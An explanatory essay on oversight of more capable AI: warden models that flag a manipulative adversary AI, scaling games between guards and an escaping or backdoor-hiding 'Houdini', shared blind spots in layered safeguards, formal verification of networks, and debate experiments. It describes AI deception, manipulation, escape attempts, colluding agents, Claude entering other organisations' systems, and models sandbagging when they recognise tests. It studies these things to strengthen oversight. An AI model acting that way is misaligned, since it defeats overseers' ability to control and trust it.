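*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a weaker AI can protect people from manipulation by a stronger one. The 120 participants, recruited online, each made four decisions while chatting with an AI: which of two candidates to hire, how much access to their computer to give a coding assistant, which business plan to present to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. In two of the four chats, picked at random, the AI was honest. In the other two it had a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards a fund that paid the broker a high fee.

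Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could send them private notes. The warden couldn't block or change messages, and participants could ignore it. The adversary was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, with written instructions but no special training.

The adversary got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for access to files, 38 for the board pitch and 19 for the hiring decision. The hiring result could have been chance in a study of this size. Giving the adversary a profile of the participant's personality and knowledge made no significant difference.

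The warden also made people too suspicious of honest AIs. With an honest AI, participants who had a warden made the right decision 8.6 points less often on average. In hiring, the warden often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. Some of these errors did little damage, because people who refused a justified request for folder access usually offered something narrower, such as uploading the one file the assistant needed. In the board pitch, however, participants talking to an honest AI chose better with a warden than without one.

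The warden is worth using only if manipulation is common enough or harmful enough. It prevents 35 wrong decisions per 100 manipulative chats and causes 8.6 per 100 honest chats. If all wrong decisions are equally bad, it does more good than harm only when more than about 20% of chats are manipulative. If only 1% are, a manipulated decision has to be more than about 24 times as bad as a mistake caused by the warden. The invoice company would probably accept the warden's mistakes to protect its customers' bank details, but not when the AI is only changing the layout of an invoice.

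Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which language models replaced the human participants. In one of the 14 scenarios, which is much like Yudkowsky's game, a confined AI asks its operator for internet access. In the main comparison, adversaries succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden and 12.3% with one. Honest agents' success also fell, by 14.8 points. Adversaries' success without a warden ranged from under 10% to over 90%, depending on the scenario and the models.

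The warden didn't have to be as capable as the adversary. The researchers tested seven model families, using the strongest model in each as the adversary and the weakest as the simulated user.

| Warden | Adversary's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| As capable as the user | 13.5% |
| Between the two | 12.8% |
| As capable as the adversary | 10.8% |

Even the weakest wardens therefore provided most of the benefit, which is encouraging for using a small, trusted model as an overseer. Some of the benefit may come from suspicion alone, because telling the simulated user to watch for manipulation worked about as well as some of the wardens. But explanations also helped, since adversaries succeeded 23 points more often when the warden could send only a fixed warning than when it could explain its concern. The simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people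 did, so the simulations are better for comparing wardens than for estimating how well one would protect a person.

### Nobody tried to persuade the warden

The adversary's published instructions tell it to win over the user and do not mention a warden. The warden's notes were private, and the simulated users were told not to reveal them. The 30.4% success rate therefore comes from an adversary that made no attempt to mislead the warden. Because the warden read everything the adversary wrote, an adversary that knew about it could have tried to influence both the warden and the user.

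The experiment shows that a bystander can often recognise manipulation aimed at someone else, even when the manipulator is the more capable AI. It doesn't show whether the adversary could have persuaded the warden. In the invoice company, the overseer makes the decision and is the target of the untrusted AI's persuasion. Its position is closer to that of the participants who had no warden, against whom the adversary achieved its goal in 65.4% of cases.

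The company could give its overseer a warden too. A hostile AI that knew about this would have two models to mislead, and the experiment gives no estimate of how often it would succeed.

The participants also dealt with each adversary only once. An adversary with a 30.4% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in three independent attempts about 66% of the time. That is roughly its success rate in a single attempt against someone with no warden.

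### Oversight across a capability gap

The wardens experiment compared only a few levels of capability. Engels and colleagues studied how oversight changes as the gap in capability between the overseer and the AI it supervises widens. They had language models play four games, each between a guard and an opponent they called Houdini.

- In Mafia, Houdini is secretly eliminating the other players, and five villagers, the guards, have to work out who it is.
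- In Debate, two Houdinis take opposite sides of a question for three rounds, and a judge who can't see the source material picks a winner.
- In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a flaw in a program, and the guard looks for it.
- In Wargames, Houdini tries to escape the guard's control, and each side responds to the other's moves.

For each game, the researchers plotted a model's skill against its general ability. They measured general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers. They expected the curve to be flat for models too weak to play, to rise in a straight line for more able ones, and to flatten again once no better play was possible. If g is general ability, the skill E is

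E(g) = E₁ for g ≤ g₁,

E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) for g between g₁ and g₂,

E(g) = E₂ for g ≥ g₂.

The slope α is the number of points of skill gained per extra point of general ability. All three parts of the curve appeared in a simple test game where players take turns counting to 21. In the oversight games, the researchers used a statistical test to decide which parts the data supported. The guard's slope was steeper than Houdini's in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, but Houdini's was steeper in Backdoor Code.

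They then used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an AI 400 points above the guard in general ability. At that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is barely better than if the judge tossed a coin. All four estimates already assume a chain of guards with the number of links that gives the best result.

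### Chains of trusted models

Vetting models one after another makes each gap smaller but adds more steps that can fail. A simple case shows when this helps. Let each point of general ability bring one point of skill to both sides, and let the guard have an advantage of A points over a Houdini of equal general ability. If a chain crosses a gap of D points in n equal steps, and the steps are independent, it works with probability

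p = [1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n).

For a gap of 400 points, the results are as follows.

| Guard's advantage at equal ability | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% |
| 800 points | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% |

Chains help only if the guard starts with an advantage. When Houdini and the guard are evenly matched at equal ability, each extra link gives Houdini another good chance to win. Engels and colleagues also found that a single step is best in games that favour Houdini. When the gap is very large and the game favours the guard, a chain can help far more than in this table. In some of their calculations, it raised the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%.

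The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the models tested. Those models were available by 2025, so the slopes may be different for current ones. The researchers told the models to deceive instead of training them to do it, and they tested only single steps. In a real chain, a mistake at one step could make later mistakes more or less likely. A hostile model that passed as trusted could approve a hostile successor on purpose, and every later check would then be worthless.

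The risk implied by a measured failure rate also depends on how often people rely on the overseer. If oversight fails with probability p each time, and one failure means a permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after k occasions is (1 − p)^k. At a 1% failure rate and one occasion a month, that chance falls below half within six years.

### When layers fail together

The figure of one in ten billion for ten weak safeguards holds only if they fail independently. Dung and Mai point out that if all ten fail in exactly the same situations, the system fails 10% of the time, as often as a single safeguard would.

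Even a small shared blind spot limits how much extra layers can help. Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks, including the 1% that exploit a blind spot all the layers share. If the layers are otherwise independent, three of them together miss about 1.07% of attacks, compared with 0.1% without the shared blind spot. Ten layers still miss 1%, because they all have the same blind spot. The 1% assumes that attacks hit the blind spot only by chance. A hostile AI that found it could exploit it every time, much as it could seek out the questions on which Bengio's Predictor is overconfident.

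A weak second safeguard that fails for different reasons than the first can therefore be more useful than a strong one that fails for the same reasons. If the first layer misses 10% of attacks, adding a second that misses only 5%, all of them attacks the first also misses, still lets 5% through. Adding one that misses 30%, independently of the first, lets 3% through.

Dung and Mai checked seven AI safety methods, including debate and Bengio's Scientist AI, against seven general ways such methods can fail. They tentatively concluded that the methods share many of these weaknesses, but also found real differences. They left out monitoring, which they consider a promising addition because it works so differently from the methods they studied.

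Models from the same developer may share blind spots, but the wardens still worked when paired with adversaries from the same developer. In the experiment with people, the adversary and the warden were both Gemini models, and most of the simulations also paired models from one family. But no adversary in the study searched for a weakness it shared with its warden.

Layers can also fail because people make mistakes in running them. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that a classifier that helps protect against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. A measured error rate is of little use for a period when part of the classifier isn't working.

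Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes another such failure. After learning that its models might have reached the open internet during security tests, the company used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the omission only while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, which turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The larger search eases concern about missing files more than concern about blind spots, because Claude was reviewing the behaviour of other Claude models.

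Shared blind spots are accidental, but AIs might also cooperate deliberately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated and coordinated with each other. That differs from an overseer siding with the agent it watches, but operators who rely on two AIs being separate should check that they are. Engels and colleagues didn't measure the effect of collusion because their version of Mafia had only one hidden opponent, but they suggest adding more to study it.

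### Low risk because of limited ability

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic's rating of "low", judging that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was probably low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

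The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

The review supports the claim that people can reasonably judge a risk to be low without proof, but it gives much less support to the claim that tested oversight is what keeps the risk low. If a model can't cause a catastrophe, the risk is low even with a bad overseer, so the absence of a catastrophe is little evidence that the overseer works.

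An argument based on limited capability also gets weaker with each new model. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. This review concerned the danger that AI could speed up AI research beyond what people can manage. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for that danger, and that Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration.

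In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic can fix its failings if safety mainly requires care and excellent operations. If the difficulties go well beyond that, he writes, "things look rather grim for everyone". Better operations could fix the unnoticed classifier gap and the missing transcripts, but they might not fix an overseer that a more capable AI can reliably mislead.

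### Measurements that could settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would repeat the wardens study with an adversary that knows about the overseer and has trained against it. Researchers could increase the adversary's training and number of attempts, and record how its success rate changes. If the rate levelled off low, an overseer with a measured failure rate would be a real safeguard, regardless of any theorems about the worst case. If the rate kept rising, a failure rate measured at one level of effort would be a poor guide to the rate at higher levels.

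Developers should also measure how often the same attack gets past all the layers. Multiplying the layers' separate failure rates takes fewer trials but assumes the layers fail independently. In a direct test, if none of n independently chosen attacks gets through, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that fewer than one attack in 10,000 gets through therefore takes about 30,000 attacks without a success, and showing fewer than one in a billion takes about three billion. The attacks also have to be as good as those the untrusted AI would devise, so testers may need an equally capable AI. For very low failure rates, testing may be impractical, and a proof would have a clear advantage.

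Researchers could test whether these measurements extend to stronger models by publishing predictions before each new model is ready. They could use curves like those of Engels and colleagues to predict how often an existing overseer will catch the new model. A series of accurate predictions would be a good reason to trust the curves a little beyond the tested range. Large errors would mean that the old overseer has to be tested against each new model before anyone relies on it.

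Safety reports could also show separately how much safety comes from the safeguards and how much from the model's limited capability. Testers could replace Anthropic's phrase "somewhat likely" with a measured rate by having a capable model attack the safeguards in earnest. Outside evaluators could make the same measurement at several companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is a precedent for such a comparison.

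All these measurements could mislead if the untrusted AI behaves differently during tests. Anthropic's report lists as limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than the company believes. A hostile AI that recognised a test could attack badly on purpose, which would make the overseer's measured failure rate too low. A soundness proof for the overseer wouldn't have this weakness, because it wouldn't depend on how the untrusted AI behaved in tests.

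## Whether a trained neural network can be verified

A soundness proof for most overseers would have to be a proof about a neural network. People write the rules of a program like Lean's kernel, whereas training sets a network's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Bengio and colleagues respond by bounding the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. Other researchers try to prove properties of the finished network directly.

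They want to prove a statement of this form:

for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in a safe set Y.

Here f is the network. For the invoice company's overseer, X might be all code changes that send customer data to an unlisted server, and Y would contain only the verdict "block". A verification tool takes f, X and Y and looks for either a proof that every input in X gives an output in Y, or a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output is outside Y. If it finds neither in the time allowed, we still don't know whether the property holds.

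### A network with two units

A network consists of simple units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and applies a fixed function to the total. One common function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z), which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a network with one input and two such units:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2.

Suppose outputs up to 1.5 are safe. The quickest method tracks the lowest and highest value of each part. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. Their difference, y, therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2, which isn't enough to prove that y is at most 1.5.

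The true range is 0 to 1. The method overestimates it because it treats the two units as independent. An output of 2 would require the same x to be 2 in the first unit and at most 1 in the second. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, warns that methods of this family "can make stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations", but says they work well in practice.

Splitting the problem into cases gives the exact answer. A unit is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise, and once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear formula. The first unit is active for every x above 0. For x from 0 to 1, the second unit is inactive, so y = x, which also runs from 0 to 1. For x above 1, the second unit is active, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

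Each unit can double the number of cases, so n units can produce 2^n cases. Modern tools therefore try to avoid splitting by bounding each unit's output between straight lines. In the example, ReLU(x − 1) is never below x − 1 and never above x/2. So y is at most x − (x − 1) = 1 and at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative. This gives the exact range without splitting. In a larger network, the gaps between the lines and the true function add up from layer to layer. If the final bound is too loose, the tool splits one unit into its two cases and recomputes the bounds for each.

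### Why the worst case is hard

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are easy to check, but no known method always finds them quickly. Here a solution is a counterexample, meaning an input for which the network violates the property. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one may take an exponentially long search.

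Verifying a network can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle, because a network can encode one. Let a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit ReLU(1 − a − b − c) returns 1 if all three are false and 0 otherwise, so it detects any violation of the rule "at least one of a, b and c is true". A network that adds up one such unit for each rule returns 0 exactly when the input solves the puzzle. A few more units can reject inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Proving that the network never returns 0 therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution. Deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is a standard NP-complete problem.

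This is a weaker obstacle than Rice's theorem, since a finite search would always settle the question. It also concerns the hardest networks of a given size, and a company can choose an easier one. An annual contest for verification tools included 100 networks built from logic puzzles with up to 100 variables. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools solved all of them.

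Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 networks from a prototype system that warns aircraft of collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units, so checking every combination of active and inactive units would involve about 10^90 cases. The method could ignore most units, and it proved, for example, that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Some of the early checks took days, and others never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools completed all 186 checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check.

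### What the tools can verify now

The field is growing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reported eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 30 sets. Its winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The winner's results on five of the sets show how much the difficulty varies.

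| Networks | Parameters | Numbers in each input | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Text filters | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image recognition (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image recognition (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image recognition (small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

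For the image networks, the property is that no small change to a particular picture alters its label. The tool verified this for every problem on a network with 138 million parameters, but for only 62% of the problems on transformers with about 1/2,000 as many parameters. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, multiply parts of their input together, which makes straight-line bounds looser. The competition's transformers had only two or three layers because the test's designers had shrunk them to make verification feasible.

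One other tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This would be a large advance if the proofs are correct, but the problem set is a poor test of that. Its designers had removed most of the problems with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. On other problem sets, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

Eight of the thirteen tools made at least one such error. One tool made 955, partly because of a last-minute bug, and α,β-CROWN made one. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second and made none. A company shouldn't have to trust any of these programs. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that a separate, simpler program could check, as Lean's kernel does for mathematics.

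A proof may also fail to hold when the network runs on a computer, because of rounding. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after each step, so an output very close to the boundary of Y can fall on either side depending on the software. The 2026 rules treat a counterexample separately if it breaks the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001. The company would want a proof for its overseer with a margin larger than any rounding error, since a hostile AI could look for inputs that put the output near the boundary.

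Even so, these tools can find failures that ordinary testing misses. One set of 60 problems includes counterexamples that its designers hid from the standard search method, which repeatedly changes an input slightly in whichever direction most worsens the output. A simple tool that relied on this search found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. A developer who tests an overseer only with standard attacks could therefore miss a hidden weakness and conclude that the overseer is safe.

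### Certificates for text

The text filters in the competition do the job closest to an overseer's. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other handles medical queries. A separate language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, which the filter classifies. To represent a sentence's possible rewordings, the designers altered its characters and words, had a language model rephrase it, and took the smallest 30-dimensional box containing the results. The property to be verified is that the filter gives every point in the box the correct label.

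Two tools settled all 1,080 of these problems and found the property false in 662 (61%). Not all of those are real failures, because a point in the box may not correspond to any sentence. A more serious limitation is that the proofs for the other 418 cover the small filter but not the language model that reads the sentence, and they don't cover a rewording that this model places outside the box.

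Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a whole language model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. They tested whether slightly shifting all the numbers that represent a text inside the model could change its most likely next token. They certified that none of the other 19 most likely tokens could replace it for 45 of 50 texts. When they compared it with the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, they certified 20 texts.

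The shifts were only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. The certified region around a text therefore contains no other text, and an AI that can attack only by writing could never produce any other point in that region. The certificates are also not full proofs, because Zhang and colleagues estimated an error term for the deeper layers by sampling and doubled it for safety. A search of 450 cases found no counterexamples. Their fully provable bound is far looser. On a small test model, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of that bound.

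Verification time also rises steeply with model size. Certifying which token one of GPT-2's early layers attends to most took about 22 seconds per text. For a version of GPT-2 nearly three times as large, it took about 45 minutes.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) cover real changes of wording. For each word in a sentence, they take the points that represent its synonyms and draw the smallest convex shape around them. Combining these shapes covers every combination of synonyms without listing them. But the tools can't yet track such a set through all of GPT-2, so they verify one layer at a time and estimate each layer's inputs from samples.

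They also found that swapping a single word for a synonym changed GPT-2's most likely next word 21% of the time. In those cases the property is false, so better tools could not prove it. A different next word doesn't necessarily mean a different verdict, and GPT-2 is far less capable than a current overseer. Still, a developer may have to make a model more robust before the property can be proven.

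Another approach, called smoothing, works for a model of any size because it treats the network as a sealed box. Suppose an overseer judges a 100-word message by looking at ten randomly chosen words, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. If an attacker replaces three words, the chance that a sample includes any of them is

1 − (90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 27%.

The other 73% of samples are unchanged, so if at least 78% of the votes were for "block", no three-word replacement can overturn the verdict, whatever flaws the network has. *CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to language models with word substitutions, using 1,000 altered versions of each text. It reports certified accuracy, the share of texts for which the guarantee covers at least a given amount of change.

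Smoothing makes the network less competent. Few people could judge an argument from ten of its words picked at random, and judging code that way would be harder still. Replacing words with synonyms damages the text less, but the guarantee then covers only attacks that use the listed synonyms. The vote share is also estimated from samples, so the result holds with high confidence, not certainty.

### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

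The tools described so far don't use any information about why a network works. If people understood its internal method, they might be able to write a much shorter proof. Suppose a network has to name the largest of ten numbers below 100. There are 10^20 possible lists, too many to check. But if the network works by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying the number that gets the most attention, someone could write a proof by checking how it treats each of the 10,000 pairs of numbers and then bounding the effect of everything else.

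In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to verify one-layer transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), researchers using this method turn their explanation of the network into a program that reads the network's parameters and returns a guaranteed minimum for its accuracy. A better explanation gives a higher minimum or a shorter proof, so the method also tests whether the researchers have understood the network.

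The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". After the explanation has accounted for most of the network's behaviour, small effects remain, and a proof must assume they all push in the worst direction. A thousand effects of up to 0.01 each could add up to 10, although random ones would usually add up to about 0.3. The researchers suggest that future work might settle for estimates of the typical case. But neither such an estimate nor a guaranteed average accuracy would hold against a hostile AI that chooses the network's inputs.

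In large models, people often study a more readable stand-in for part of the network, whose units carry labels such as "cultivating a pathogen". An overseer could use these labels to read the untrusted AI's internal state instead of relying on what it writes. Ladner and Althoff showed that lightly rewording a dangerous request can replace the pathogen labels with ones about workplace culture, so an overseer relying on the labels would let the request through. They also proved limits on how far a stand-in can differ from the part of GPT-2 it replaces, and a special form of training reduced one of these limits by about 90%. But only two or three of the 20 strongest labels provably survived rewording.

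*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes to match types of transformer with abstract machines that theorists already understand. This could show what a design can or can't compute, however it is trained. Such results would help prove that an overseer can't do something, such as count beyond a certain depth, but verifying an overseer also requires proof that it does its job reliably.

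### No one can yet write down "misleading"

"All misleading arguments" has no agreed formal description, so even a faster tool would have no set X to work with. By contrast, "all texts that differ from this one in at most three words" is a complete formal description. For a 1,000-word text and a 50,000-word vocabulary, it covers about 2 × 10^22 texts, but a program can instantly tell whether a given text is among them, and a proof can treat them as a group.

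Small changes of wording are a poor substitute. "This module never sends data out" and "this module always sends data out" differ by one word, and an overseer should treat them differently. Restricting the changes to synonyms helps, but a hostile AI writes all 6,000 lines itself and doesn't have to stay close to any text the company has tested.

A true note can mislead by leaving something out, so a formal description would have to cover the message and the facts it concerns, and perhaps what the reader already knows. In an argument about whether the late-fee rule is fair, people don't agree on which facts are relevant.

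A developer could train a second network to recognise misleading arguments and define X as everything it flags. That definition is precise, but the proof would show only that the overseer resists arguments the second network flags, so it would not rule out an argument that fools both.

Image researchers face a similar difficulty, since nobody can formally describe all photographs of a car. One set of problems in the competition uses a network that generates pictures of a car at a given distance. X is every picture this network can produce from a small range of values for five input numbers, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 problems. A company might define X as every message a particular AI could write in reply to a given set of requests. If that AI were the untrusted one, X would be exactly the right set. But the tool would have to analyse both models together, which is far beyond the scale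 it can handle now, and repeat the analysis whenever either model changed.

The company could instead describe the harm and let X include every argument for it. For example, "all changes that send customer data to an unlisted server, with any covering note" is close to a formal description. But if engineers can define a harm that precisely, they can often write an ordinary program that checks for it conservatively, and proving that program correct is much easier than proving a network correct. A company needs a trained overseer mainly for judgments that nobody can reduce to rules.

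The aircraft networks show that partial specifications can still be worthwhile. Nobody has defined the ideal warning for every situation, but engineers were able to state some conditions that any good system must meet. They could prove similar things about an overseer, for example that it never approves a change containing a server address on a blocked list. Such proofs would permanently rule out some failures, but not harms that the conditions don't cover.

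### Ways round the problem

Simpler overseers are easier to verify but tend to be less capable. Developers can train networks to make proofs easier, and the competition included some of the best such image classifiers. One labelled 83.5% of test pictures correctly, and for 66% of the pictures there was also a proof that no tiny change would alter the correct label. When the proof had to cover changes four times as large, a network of the same design labelled 57% correctly and had proofs for 35%. A wider network tested on the smaller changes was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14% of its pictures, compared with 7% for the narrower one. An overseer simple enough to verify might therefore miss a subtle theft that one that is harder to verify would catch.

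Restricting the input preserves more of the guarantee. The aircraft networks read only five numbers, so a tool can cover every input they might receive. An overseer of code could read a short list of measurements, such as how many files a change touches and how many new network connections it opens. The company could then demand a proof that opening more connections never lowers the risk score. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of comparable requirements for networks that help run databases and video streaming, and α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in it. The untrusted AI could no longer argue with such an overseer, but it could hide the harm in something the overseer doesn't measure.

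The most practical course today is to prove something about the program around the network, which requires no analysis of the network itself. The company could run newly approved code without network access until a person lists the servers it may contact. If the software that enforces this is correct, the code can't send data anywhere else, even if the untrusted AI persuades the overseer to approve everything. The proof covers only harms that the surrounding program can block, so it would not help with an unfair late fee, and the person who approves the servers could still be persuaded.

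For physical systems, engineers can sometimes verify the network and its surroundings together. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems in one set about whether a neural controller keeps a simulated drone stable, producing 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. This was possible because the drone's state consists of six numbers and a small network approximates its motion. There is no comparable model of how an argument affects an overseer.

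### Results that would change the picture

A proof covering all of GPT-2 under synonym changes would be an early sign of progress. Ladner and Althoff propose to build one by showing that everything one layer can output falls within the set verified for the next. Their verified sets are still about five times too small at the sixth layer. Completing this proof, and then doing the same for a model good enough to review code, would show that scale is an engineering problem.

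A usable description of misleading input would matter more. Researchers could test one by publishing it, then paying skilled people and using AI systems to search for arguments that mislead an overseer but don't fit the description. If a long and well-funded search found almost none, a proof covering the described inputs would be very valuable, even if it applied to only one kind of claim, such as what a piece of code does. If new examples kept turning up, a proof would protect the overseer only against the kinds of deception people had already thought of.

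Sceptics could also strengthen their case by showing both that any network competent enough to judge ordinary arguments must accept some misleading ones, and that an attacker could find them with realistic effort. Neither the NP-completeness result nor the theorems about arbitrary programs establish this.

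## Whether real judges side with the truth in debates

Nobody can yet prove that a trained network judges arguments correctly, but researchers can measure how often judges get debates right. The theorems about debate assume that the judge answers the last small question correctly. Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie also depends on the judge, because a refutation works only if the judge recognises it.

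### How the experiments work

Most experiments give the debaters some advantage over the judge, such as a text that only the debaters can read. The experimenters choose a question with one right and one wrong answer and assign one answer to each debater. After a few rounds of argument, the judge picks an answer, and the experimenters count how often the judge is right.

The usual control is consultancy, in which one person or AI argues alone and the judge may ask questions. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant is right only half the time. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, intended this as a worst-case version of current training, in which human ratings can reward an AI for merely sounding right. Real AI systems are right more than half the time on many questions,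 which makes them more useful advisers than the consultant, so debate can beat this control fairly easily.

The judge in these experiments usually reads the whole debate and decides the whole question, whereas the judge in the theorems answers one narrow question at the end. Poor results therefore wouldn't refute the theorems, and good results wouldn't confirm their assumption about the judge, because the judge must also be right about the particular questions a dishonest debater steers towards.

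### Debates about a hidden text

Michael and colleagues had judges answer difficult questions about science fiction stories they couldn't read. The debaters could read the stories, and software marked their exact quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. Nineteen people took part, including twelve students from New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, although the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

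Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Human consultants who defended a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar stories with stronger AI debaters and found that debate clearly helped both human and AI judges.

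| Debaters and judges | Judge without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People argue, people judge (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 argues, people judge (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo argues, people judge (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo argues, an AI judges (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

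Much of the benefit of debate came from the quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed them, AI judges became less accurate, because the debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judges were more accurate when debaters could only quote than when they could also argue, so on balance the arguments helped the debater with the wrong answer.

Judging is also easier when the judge only lacks access to a text than when the judge is less able than the debaters. If a sentence in the story describes the captain leaving the ship, the honest debater can quote it and the judge will understand it. The invoice company's overseer already has all 6,000 lines of code, so pointing it to the right line helps only if it can work out what that line does.

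### When the judge can see everything

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with AI judges that were mostly weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, it gave little or no improvement over letting the judge answer alone.

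In another version of the experiment, the AI chose which answer to defend, as a real AI would. When it argued alone, it convinced the judge equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against it, the judge rejected wrong answers much more often and accepted right ones only slightly less often. This trade-off is useful when the overseer's priority is to avoid approving something harmful.

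*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied newer models on programming problems and logic puzzles, again with nothing hidden. One AI wrote a solution and defended it, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised that score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. In those three pairs, the share of wrong solutions the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct ones as before.

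The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In a sample of correct verdicts from one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Neither condition held in either unsuccessful pair, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The invoice company could test for both before relying on a critic, but the critics here were free to agree with a correct solution, and nobody had trained them to mislead.

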